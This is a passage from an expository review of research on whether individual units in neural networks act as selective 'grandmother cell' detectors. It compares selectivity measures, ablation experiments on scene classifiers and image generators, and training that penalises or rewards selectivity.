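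Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, tested this explanation by varying the task. Their network had one input unit for each of ten opening consonants, ten vowels and ten closing consonants, which allowed 1,000 possible words. Some copies learned to repeat one word at a time, and others learned to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. The training vocabulary had either 30 or 300 words. To find localist units, the team showed each trained network all 1,000 words and calculated a score for each hidden unit and letter:

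selectivity = weakest response to any word with the letter − strongest response to any word without it

A score above zero means the two sets of responses don't overlap. Only the network trained on lists from the large vocabulary learned such units. In that network, 29 of the 200 hidden units had a score above 0.1 for some letter, and 14 of them reached at least 0.5. One unit was active for every word with a K and inactive for all other words.

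With only 30 words to choose from, the network could apparently resolve an ambiguous sum by guessing the most likely familiar words, so it failed almost completely on lists of new words. With 300 words, too many combinations fitted each sum, and the network learned letter units instead. It could then repeat lists of words it had never seen.

The team also removed the selective units one at a time. On average, the network then failed on about a quarter of the words with the relevant letter and almost none of the others. But the most selective units weren't always the most important. Removing the unit with the highest score in the network, 0.99 for the letter I, caused no errors on words with an I, while removing another I unit that scored only 0.42 caused errors on all of them.

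These letter units are less impressive than they sound, because the input was already localist for letters. Every K reached the network in exactly the same form, and a hidden unit only had to preserve that signal. A butterfly unit in a vision network has to respond to photographs that may have hardly a pixel in common. (The "cot" unit is a little more impressive, since it had to combine several letters.)

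Localist units can also emerge in networks that don't have to hold several things in memory at once. Bowers reports that a small network trained on one photograph of a face at a time, with several photographs of each person, learned 16 localist units among its 500 hidden units.

A localist unit may respond to things other than its own concept, as the "blue" unit does in the interactive activation model. In a reading model with about 30,000 word units, each unit responded above its resting level to roughly 50 words. A unit still counts as localist under this standard if some threshold separates its response to its own word from its responses to all the others.

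### Five measures of selectivity

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked for units like these in AlexNet. They used about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They recorded 233 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer and about 5,000 of the 8,192 neurons in the two fully connected hidden layers (fc6 and fc7). The table gives their main measures for a unit and a class, such as monarch butterflies.

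| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Whether every monarch activates the unit more than every other picture does |
| Precision | Share of the 60 pictures with the strongest responses that show monarchs |
| Class selectivity index | (mean response to monarchs − mean response to the rest) / (sum of the two means) |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of monarchs that activate the unit more than every other picture does |
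| Informedness | Recall + specificity − 1 |

Recall is the share of monarch pictures that activate a unit above a threshold, and specificity is the share of other pictures that fall below it. For each unit, Gale and colleagues chose the threshold and class that gave the highest informedness, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that responds equally often to monarchs and to everything else. Their version of precision uses ImageNet's labels, whereas Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the most active regions.

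None of the hidden units tested was localist. Beyond that, results for the same layer varied widely with the measure used. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 0.08, for an fc7 neuron with a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies. At least one picture of something else therefore activated this neuron more strongly than 92 per cent of the monarch pictures did.

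The class selectivity index is high for so many neurons because it compares averages. An index of 0.9 means that the average response to the best class is 19 times the average response to everything else. If a neuron doesn't respond to most pictures, its average for everything else is tiny, so even a modest average for one class gives a high index. One fc7 neuron had an index of 0.94 for its best class, but only 11 of its 100 strongest responses were to that class. Another had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest responses was orangutans.

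Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, constructed cases where the index fails completely. A unit that responds to a single picture of one class and to nothing else has an index of 1, the same as a grandmother cell. A unit that responds to every picture, but always slightly more to one class, can be perfectly localist and have an index of only 0.06. (Average responses of 0.9 and 0.8 would give this result.)

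Recall at perfect precision has the opposite problem. It is so strict that even output units score badly. The 2019 study measured the output layer before and after its final step, which converts the 1,000 outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Before that step, the average score was about 5 per cent. The goldfinch unit, one of the best, scored 8.4 per cent before the step and 95.2 per cent after it.

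The best hidden neuron, at 8 per cent, did about as well as one of the best output units before the final step, although the network classified every goldfinch picture correctly. The network can do this because it picks the highest of its 1,000 outputs for each picture, so the goldfinch unit has to respond more strongly than the other output units to each goldfinch picture but doesn't need one threshold that works for all pictures. A single odd picture among 720,000 can also ruin a unit's score. A score of 8 per cent therefore rules out a grandmother cell, but it doesn't show that a unit is useless.

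### The monarch butterfly unit

Neuron 1199 in fc6 had 59 monarch butterflies among its 60 strongest responses, a precision of 0.98. Its class selectivity index was 0.92. It easily passes the 75 per cent standard that Zhou and colleagues used.

But the collection contained 1,241 correctly classified monarchs, so a threshold just below the top 60 gives a recall of only about 5 per cent. The other monarchs were spread over the whole range of responses. Their average response was 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and the neuron did not respond to 72 of them.

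A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also more pictures of other things. At the best threshold, the neuron's informedness was 0.82 and at least 82 per cent of monarch pictures passed. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the pictures above this threshold showed something else. They report a similar figure for the most informative neuron they found, another monarch unit with an informedness of 0.91.

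They call the 99 per cent figure a "false alarm rate", which is confusing because their own list of measures uses that term for the share of *other* pictures that pass the threshold. For the neuron with an informedness of 0.91, that share can't be more than 9 per cent. The 99 per cent is the share of pictures *above the threshold* that aren't monarchs. It also seems slightly too high, though this doesn't change the conclusion. If 9 per cent of the other pictures passed, there would be about 65,000 of them, compared with at most 1,241 monarchs, so about 98 per cent of the pictures above the threshold would not be monarchs.

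Most of these errors happen because monarchs were rare, making up only about one in 580 of the pictures. If a neuron responded above a threshold to 90 per cent of the monarchs, it could respond that strongly to only about one in 650 of the other pictures for half the pictures above the threshold to show monarchs, and few detectors of any kind are that accurate.

Gale and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to some unknown feature that is weakly correlated with monarchs. The correlation may be stronger than that, since the neuron was silent for about 83 per cent of all pictures but only 6 per cent of monarchs. Gale and colleagues compared neurons only with ImageNet's categories, so their method, like network dissection, can test for only a limited set of concepts. If the neuron responded reliably to orange wings with black veins, for instance, it would fail as a monarch detector because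 some photographs of monarchs hide the wings and some other insects have similar ones.

The team accepts that how to define "object detector" is partly a matter of choice. They suggest it is reasonable to require, at minimum, that a unit have a threshold at which it detects more than half of a category and is right more often than wrong. They found no hidden unit in AlexNet that they thought deserved the name.

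They also ran a test that didn't depend on ImageNet's categories. For each unit, an image generator produced 100 pictures adjusted to activate it as strongly as possible, and volunteers judged whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers saw something in common for 59 per cent of the output units, but for only 4 per cent of the filters in the last convolutional layer and 3 per cent of the neurons in fc6. Even when volunteers named an object, it often didn't match the unit's responses to real photographs. For one filter, they saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but its highest class selectivity index was for computer monitors.

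This share is much lower than the human ratings of real photographs had suggested. Part of the gap is probably because the earlier raters saw small regions cut out of photographs, which are easier to recognise than generated images, and could also name colours and textures.

### Do bus detectors detect buses?

Gale and colleagues had measured AlexNet's units by whole pictures, and AlexNet is an old network, so they also examined units that Zhou and colleagues had identified as bus detectors by network dissection. These included 25 units in one layer of a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, 17 in the same layer of a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, and seven in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They tested these units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses.

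The units responded to buses, but also to other things. The VGG-16 unit with the highest IoU (0.15) had an average response of 132 for buses and 16 for other pictures. But it was active for 64 per cent of the other pictures, and only 45 of its 100 strongest responses were to buses. Even the best of the 49 units had only 58 buses among its top 100, though chance would give fewer than one. Several units had no buses in their top 100, including the one with the highest IoU in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet.

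One possible defence is that network dissection scores each unit on how well its active region matches the outline of a concept, and was never meant to classify whole pictures. Zhou and colleagues had written that their measurement did not gauge discriminative power. The test pictures were also different, and a unit that marks buses fairly well in street scenes may respond even more strongly to some of the fire engines and trams in ImageNet.

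Network dissection also treats all active pixels alike, however far they are above the threshold. A unit that responds moderately to many buses and much more strongly to a few other things could therefore have a respectable IoU for buses, even though none of its 100 strongest responses would be to buses.

This defence explains the disagreement, but it doesn't justify the word "detector". If buses covered the same total area as the VGG-16 unit's active region, only about a quarter of that region would lie on buses, so the unit would be wrong more often than right even on the task used in network dissection.

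### One airplane unit, two very different scores

Bau and colleagues tested one unit on whole pictures, and the result looks much better. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16 matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. None of the network's 365 scene labels named airplanes, though five, such as "runway" and "hangar", had to do with aviation. The team used the unit to distinguish ImageNet's two airplane categories, airliners and warplanes, from the other 998. Counting a picture as an airplane whenever the unit's strongest activation was above 23.4 gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent.

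Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so it gives airplanes and all other pictures equal weight however rare airplanes are. Bau and colleagues report only the average. If the two error rates were equal, the unit would miss 14.4 per cent of airplanes and wrongly pick out 14.4 per cent of all other pictures. The table applies these rates to two collections of pictures, one with the same mix as the sample Bau and colleagues plotted and one with 100 pictures from each ImageNet category.

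| Collection | Airplanes picked out | Other pictures picked out | Share that are airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 airplanes, 1,000 others | 856 | 144 | 86% |
| 200 airplanes, 99,800 others | 171 | 14,371 | 1% |

As with the 50 tulips earlier, the same unit looks reliable or useless depending on how many other pictures are in the test. The exact figure in the second row depends on assuming equal error rates. A unit that picked out 75 per cent of the airplanes and 3.8 per cent of the other pictures would have the same balanced accuracy, and about 4 per cent of the pictures it picked out would be airplanes.

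Most of the disagreement between the two groups comes down to this difference. Informedness is simply twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the airplane unit has an informedness of 0.71. The monarch neuron that Gale and colleagues rejected scored 0.82, which is a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent. By the measure that Bau and colleagues used, it is a better detector than the airplane unit. (It had an easier time, because AlexNet was trained to recognise monarchs and the test used only pictures that it classified correctly.)

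A unit this unreliable can still be useful to the network. With equal error rates, an airplane is about six times as likely as another object to pass the threshold. This difference is too small for the unit to identify airplanes in a varied collection on its own, as a grandmother cell would have to, but later layers can combine the unit's output with evidence from other units.

Units in image-generating networks can be similarly unreliable. Bau and colleagues took a unit in the kitchen generator that matched parts of windows and used it to predict whether a picture would contain a large window. The prediction was right 78.2 per cent of the time, but the network often drew large windows without activating the unit.

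### Which measures notice a wrong label?

The choice of measure also changes how many selective units a network seems to have. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) applied four common tests of face selectivity to a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. When they treated each position in an activation map as a separate unit, up to 20 per cent of a layer's units passed a test that required a response to faces about twice as strong as to other things, but no more than 3 per cent passed any of the other three. When they treated each filter as one unit, the most units, up to 35 per cent, passed a different test, which measured the difference between average responses relative to their spread.

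The four tests' rankings of the filters also correlated only weakly with a ranking based on removing filters (at most 0.29 in absolute value). Yet when Lado and Dobs took 96 filters chosen by each test and trained a classifier to tell 100 people apart, all four sets did about equally well. Information about faces seems to be spread widely enough that the choice of filters hardly matters for this task.

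In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether the measures give a lower score when someone makes a correct label worse. Their simplest example is a unit that responds only to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label for the unit | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
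| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is the share of the unit's responses that fit the label, so it can't distinguish "pet" from the overly broad "animal". Recall is the share of labelled pictures that activate the unit, so it can't distinguish "pet" from the overly narrow "dog". Only IoU is highest for the correct label alone. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

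They turned this example into two tests for 18 measures, using units from several vision and language models. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of a concept's labels. In the extra labels test, they added the label to random inputs until the number of labels had doubled. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, and also for simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

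| Measure | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy of the unit as a classifier | 64% | 99% |
| Difference between average responses | 60% | 99% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Precision is the share of a unit's strongest responses that fit the label. It fails because adding extra labels can never reduce that share. Human ratings of top pictures rely on this measure. The difference between average responses is the numerator of the class selectivity index, so the index may well share that difference's weakness, though Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test the index.

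Balanced accuracy fails mainly for rare concepts, and the airplane unit shows why. If half of the 200 airplanes in the larger collection lost their labels, the unit would still pick out 85.6 per cent of the labelled airplanes. The about 86 unlabelled airplanes it picks out would now count as mistakes, but they would be added to more than 14,000 existing mistakes. Balanced accuracy would therefore fall by less than 0.0004, too little to count in the test, even though the share of the unit's choices that are correct would fall by half.

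Oikarinen and colleagues found that most of the failures occurred because the concepts were rare. When a concept appeared in more than 10 per cent of inputs, every measure except precision detected the extra labels. Ordinary accuracy also does badly with rare concepts because most inputs neither show the concept nor activate the unit, and these inputs count as correct whatever the label is.

Five measures passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. But correlation failed when the team calculated it from 25 of the strongest responses and 25 random inputs, a common shortcut in research on language models, because this sample gave the strongest responses far too much influence.

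These tests support network dissection's formula but not its cut-off of 0.04. A measure can correctly give worse labels lower scores without showing what score is high enough to justify a label.

The team also compared the measures on units whose concepts they already knew, such as output units. They scored every unit with every label and checked how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives close to 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by IoU at 0.81 and precision at 0.67. IoU probably does worse than correlation because it ignores how far a response is above the threshold. This is also why a unit with no buses among its 100 strongest responses could count as a bus detector.

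## What happens to the network when its concept units are removed?

A unit can respond to beds without helping the network recognise bedrooms. To check, researchers ablate the unit by setting its output to zero, then count the new mistakes. If the network had a single grandmother cell for bedrooms, removing it would destroy the network's ability to recognise bedrooms and leave every other category intact. Removing any one unit would make almost no difference to any category if information about bedrooms were spread evenly across the layer.

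Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell these two cases apart when a network has many categories. With 365 equally common categories, losing one completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 100 / 365, or 0.27 percentage points. The maximum drop is 0.1 points with 1,000 categories and 10 points with ten.

### Are selective units more important than others?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective units are also the ones a network needs most. They tested a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small pictures in ten categories, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they calculated the class selectivity index, then removed the unit and measured how much the network's error on test pictures rose.

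In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had little effect. In the ten-category convolutional network, the correlation was −0.428, so the *less* selective units tended to matter more. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. In the ResNet, selective units again mattered no more than others. Mutual information, which also captures what a unit conveys about several classes, gave similar results to the selectivity index. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with no obvious preference.

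Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that do well on new pictures depend less on particular units. They shuffled some of the training labels, so that a network could learn those pictures only by memorising them, and then removed more and more units in random order. Networks that had memorised more labels generally lost accuracy sooner. Among 200 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. They attribute this to memorising using up more of a network's capacity, so that removing a unit is more likely to destroy something the network needs.

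The ImageNet result is weak evidence against grandmother cells, because removing even a perfect one would barely have changed the average accuracy over 1,000 categories. The two ten-category networks provide stronger evidence, since losing a whole category there would have been obvious. But Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity only for the classes the networks were trained to name, and they acknowledge that units selective for other features might behave differently. For example, a bed unit in a scene network responds to bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so it can be quite selective for beds without being very selective for any one class.

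### Counting the damage class by class

In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues agreed that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy, but they measured the change for each class as well. In an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50 points, and accuracy also fell for fountains and hot springs.

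These figures are compatible with the tiny change in the average. A fall of 0.2 points across 365 classes is a net loss of about 73 points when the changes in all the classes are added up, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. (The accuracies are rounded, so the true total could be anywhere from 37 to 110.)

In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Yet for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates a unit's importance, because some class will do badly by chance. The comparison with random directions helps correct for this, because chance inflates the drops for random directions too. Those drops were still smaller than the drops for single units in both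 AlexNet and a ResNet.

The class-by-class results also explain why Morcos and colleagues found no benefit from selectivity. In the scene network, removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Removing a unit that closely matched a labelled concept also hurt the worst-hit class more, though this relationship was weaker, probably because a concept such as "bed" is useful for several classes.

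Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a unit's concept could predict which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on the concept scores of units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on units from two others. For 39 per cent of units, it correctly predicted which of the 365 classes lost the most accuracy. A label from network dissection is therefore a useful clue to what a unit does, even if the unit is an unreliable detector of the concept.

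For most classes, no single unit was essential, so the team also removed units in groups. For each class, they repeatedly removed whichever remaining unit most lowered the network's accuracy on that class. On average, removing five units lowered that accuracy by 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. They apparently used the same pictures to choose the units and to measure the losses, which would make the losses look somewhat larger than they are.

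### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues avoided that problem in 2020 by ranking the units on training pictures and measuring the drop in accuracy on new ones. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Naming the right scene out of 365 (chance is 0.27%) |
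|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski-resort scores are balanced accuracies, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50 per cent. If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4 per cent means that it recognises about 63 per cent of ski resorts. By the same calculation, it recognises about 28 per cent without the four units and 7 per cent without the twenty. (The calculation doesn't work for the last row, because a network with only 20 units left may well label many other scenes as ski resorts.)

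The results for ski resorts are typical. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 units most important to a class lowered the score for that class to an average of 53.0 per cent. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered the score by an average of only 3.6 points.

The loss of one class looks like what a grandmother-cell account predicts, except that it takes the removal of a group of units and also affects other scenes. Overall accuracy falls from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent, a net loss of about 256 percentage points when summed over all the classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those points, so most of the loss must fall on other scenes. This makes sense because the units detect snow and trees, which are useful for recognizing many outdoor scenes.

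For each unit, Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which it was among the four most important units. Units important to more classes tended to match a concept more closely, while those important to one class or none had lower IoU scores. One would expect the reverse if the most interpretable units were grandmother cells for scenes. A unit that helps with a single class may respond to a mixture of details that has no name, while a feature useful for many classes is more likely to be an ordinary object.

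An experiment with altered pictures also suggests that the network relies on these small groups. Bau and colleagues changed pictures too slightly for people to see, but enough to make the network give a wrong answer, such as "bedroom" for a ski resort. In that example, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and the units for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 altered pictures, the units that changed most were the ones important to the right answer or to the wrong one.

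### Removing trees and adding doors

A scene classifier has no output for beds or snow, so removing a bed unit can show only how the classification of scenes that contain beds changes. Removing even a perfect grandmother cell for beds would affect several scene classes. A network that generates pictures allows a more direct test, because researchers can remove the units for an object and see whether the object disappears.

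Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, did this with generative adversarial networks, which learn to turn lists of random numbers into realistic pictures. To measure how far a set of units causes an object, they compared two versions of each picture:

causal effect = amount of the object with the units forced on − amount of the object with the units set to zero

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they searched for the sets of units with the largest effect. In a network that generates conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people from the pictures. Switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or most of the windows. But tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser when their units were switched off, and windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms.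 Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the network has learned that a scene must contain it, as a conference room must contain chairs.

Another reason to expect some objects to survive is that many units match them. In a network that generates living rooms, 65 of the 512 units in one layer matched sofas, so removing any 20 units from that layer would leave at least 45 that match sofas.

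In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units that best matched trees. Removing them reduced the tree pixels in 10,000 generated pictures by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed the same, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. This is good evidence that the tree units help to draw trees and do little else. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees.

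Switching units on has less predictable effects. When the team forced 20 door units to a high value at one position, the network often added a door if that position was on a building, most easily where there was already a window. The door's size and style matched the building. The same change almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. The door units don't determine by themselves whether a door appears, because later layers combine their activity with information about the surroundings.

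Some units made the pictures worse. *GAN Dissection* examined the pictures that activated each unit most, identified 20 units associated with visible flaws, and switched those units off. People preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4 per cent of the time. Switching off 20 random units instead gave a figure of 49.9 per cent, about what one would expect if the pictures looked equally good.

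### When removing a unit changes nothing

An ablation may do no damage simply because the unit has a duplicate. Suppose a network has two identical bed units, A and B, and needs at least one of them to recognise bedrooms:

| Units working | Bedrooms recognised |
|---|---|
| A and B | 60% |
| Only A | 60% |
| Only B | 60% |
| Neither | 0% |

Removing either unit alone has no effect, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. This may be why one of the most selective letter units in Bowers and colleagues' memory network could be removed without causing any errors on its letter. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) also finds, in a mathematical model, that a component of a redundant code can matter even though removing it has no effect.

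Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found signs of such redundancy in a very small digit-recognition network, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and ten in its second. Removing a pair of units did more damage than the sum of removing each one separately. Four of the 20 units in the first layer seemed to matter little on their own. Another came fairly close to the grandmother-cell prediction. Removing it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points and mostly affected the digit 1. But removing the most important unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, and accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points.

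The same team removed up to 80 per cent of the filters in a layer of VGG-19, a larger convolutional network. The network regained most of its accuracy after one more pass through the training pictures. The remaining filters can thus easily learn to compensate, though they may not have done the removed filters' job before the retraining.

One way to give duplicates proper credit is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a group's earnings among its members. To calculate it, one adds the units to an empty network in every possible order and averages how much each unit improves accuracy when it arrives:

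value of a unit = average of (accuracy with the unit and all earlier ones − accuracy with only the earlier ones)

In the example, unit A adds 60 points if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 30. B's value is also 30.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated these values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, by sampling the possible orders. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered overall accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. A few filters therefore matter to many classes. The filters with the highest values were more common in the early layers, where they responded to simple properties such as white, black or vertical stripes.

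To find filters that mattered to a particular class, Ghorbani and Zou first excluded the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of the four classes they present, removing the top 40 of the remaining filters sharply lowered accuracy on that class but left overall accuracy intact. Removing just ten lowered accuracy on carousels to 20 per cent. Not all of these filters detected the class itself. One of the most important filters for zebras responded to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms.

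Ablation can also make a unit look more important than it is, because any sudden change to a layer may disrupt the layers after it. The damage depends on the value that replaces the unit's output. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero, perhaps because zero is a normal value for a unit that is usually inactive.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) measured this side effect for whole blocks of layers. They replaced a block's output with its average, then made a change of exactly the same size but with the channels shuffled, making it unrelated to what the block computed. In MambaVision, which combines two kinds of processing block, the shuffled change did almost as much damage as the ablation. In a standard vision transformer, the ablation was worse by up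 to 4.2 points. Removing all of MambaVision's blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added up, so the blocks also compensate for one another.

These results are about blocks, and single units may behave differently. For units, the comparison with random directions is a similar check, and it suggests that disruption alone doesn't explain the damage Zhou and colleagues found. Testing one unit at a time, as they did, probably still underestimates how much the network uses units that have duplicates.

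### Do the units that respond also do the work?

More recent experiments have looked for important units by directly measuring their effect on the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues estimated how much each channel of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the network's score for its answer, then looked for groups of channels that tended to contribute together. For the class "black widow", removing 2 per cent of a layer's channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. When the team kept only the channels they had selected for the class, the network could still recognise black widows but little else.

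Channels chosen in this way affected a class more than channels chosen by their activations, so removing fewer of them was enough to eliminate the class. Melander and colleagues also found that contributions were sparser than activations in every layer they examined. Many channels respond to an image but have little influence on the network's answer, and a strongly active channel can even count against that answer. The method worked less well on a vision transformer.

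Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, found a sharper separation between the neurons that respond to a feature and those that are useful to the network's task. They studied a vision transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, and looked for neurons that respond to speckle, the grainy noise in them. They showed the network a noisy scene and reset chosen neurons to the values they had for a clean version of it. Resetting the 36 neurons most reliably selective for speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse. Resetting 64 other neurons, about 2 per cent of one layer, recovered 44.1 per cent of the quality lost to the noise.

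The network has to ignore speckle, though, so it isn't very surprising that the neurons that respond to it aren't the ones that represent the scene. When a network has to recognise a category, the units selective for it can be essential as a group. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the 10 per cent of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition, while suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had little effect on it. Driving 15 per cent of the face units made the model report a face for nearly every picture. These results fit the pattern that a grandmother-cell account predicts, except that they involve a large group of units and faces in general.

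### How widely do classes share units?

The VGG-16 results give a rough idea of how information about each class is distributed across the layer. Twenty units are about 4 per cent of the layer. If the information were spread evenly, removing those units would hardly affect performance, and the network would perform much worse with only those units than with the whole layer. The results for ski resorts and the averages over all classes rule out an even spread.

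The removal results don't fit one cell per class either. The layer has 512 units and the network has only 365 classes, so each class could have had its own unit, but each relies on a group instead. With 20 units per class, the groups have 7,300 places in total, so each unit belongs to about 14 groups on average. Bau and colleagues chose to test groups of 20, and the true groups probably have no sharp boundaries, but classes would have to share units if the average group had much more than one.

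This is a sparse code for scenes, but the units might still form a localist code for the objects in them, with one unit for snow and another for trees. Experiments on the image generators make that unlikely, at least for the objects tested, because removing the 20 units that best matched trees left almost half of the tree pixels in place.

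## Can a network do well without selective units?

Removing units from a trained network shows which units it relies on, but not whether it had to learn them. During training, later layers adjust to the units before them, so they may come to depend on a bed unit even though they could have learned to recognise bedrooms another way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training to make units more or less selective than usual, and measured how well the networks performed.

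### Adding selectivity to the training loss

Their method adds one term to the quantity that training tries to lower:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

The classification error is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The mean selectivity is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't count more than narrow ones. Leavitt and Morcos left the output layer out of the average because it has to be selective.

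When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity; a positive α has the opposite effect. With α = −1, for example, lowering the mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the total loss as long as the classification error rises by less than 0.13.

They trained 20 copies of each network for every value of α. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes of even smaller ones.

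| Network and pictures | Usual selectivity | Reduced selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
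| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

A unit with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its best class as it does, on average, to the others. At 0.01, the difference is only about 2 per cent. The networks could therefore lose nearly all of their units' preferences for particular classes and still classify pictures almost as well. But the preferences were fairly weak to begin with, since a grandmother cell for a class would have an index of 1.

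Leavitt and Morcos take the improvement in ResNet18 as a sign that the usual amount of selectivity can limit a network's performance. The penalty might also have helped by making the training pictures harder to memorise, as dropout does. It stopped helping when it was too strong, and accuracy fell progressively once the mean selectivity dropped below about 0.10.

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly even with the smallest reward tested (α = 0.1), and was down to about 25 per cent at α = 5. ResNet20's accuracy had fallen 5 points by α = 0.7.

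At α = 0.7, most units in ResNet20 still responded to over 80 per cent of the pictures, so the reward had not simply silenced them, although a unit that rarely responds can easily get a high index. Some units did stop responding altogether, so Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a nonlinearity that prevents this, and accuracy still collapsed.

The effect also depended on the layer. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Penalising it in only the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. Class selectivity seems more useful near the output, where the network has to choose a class.

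### Did the selectivity move to combinations of units?

A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its axes, which can make single units less selective without losing any information. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

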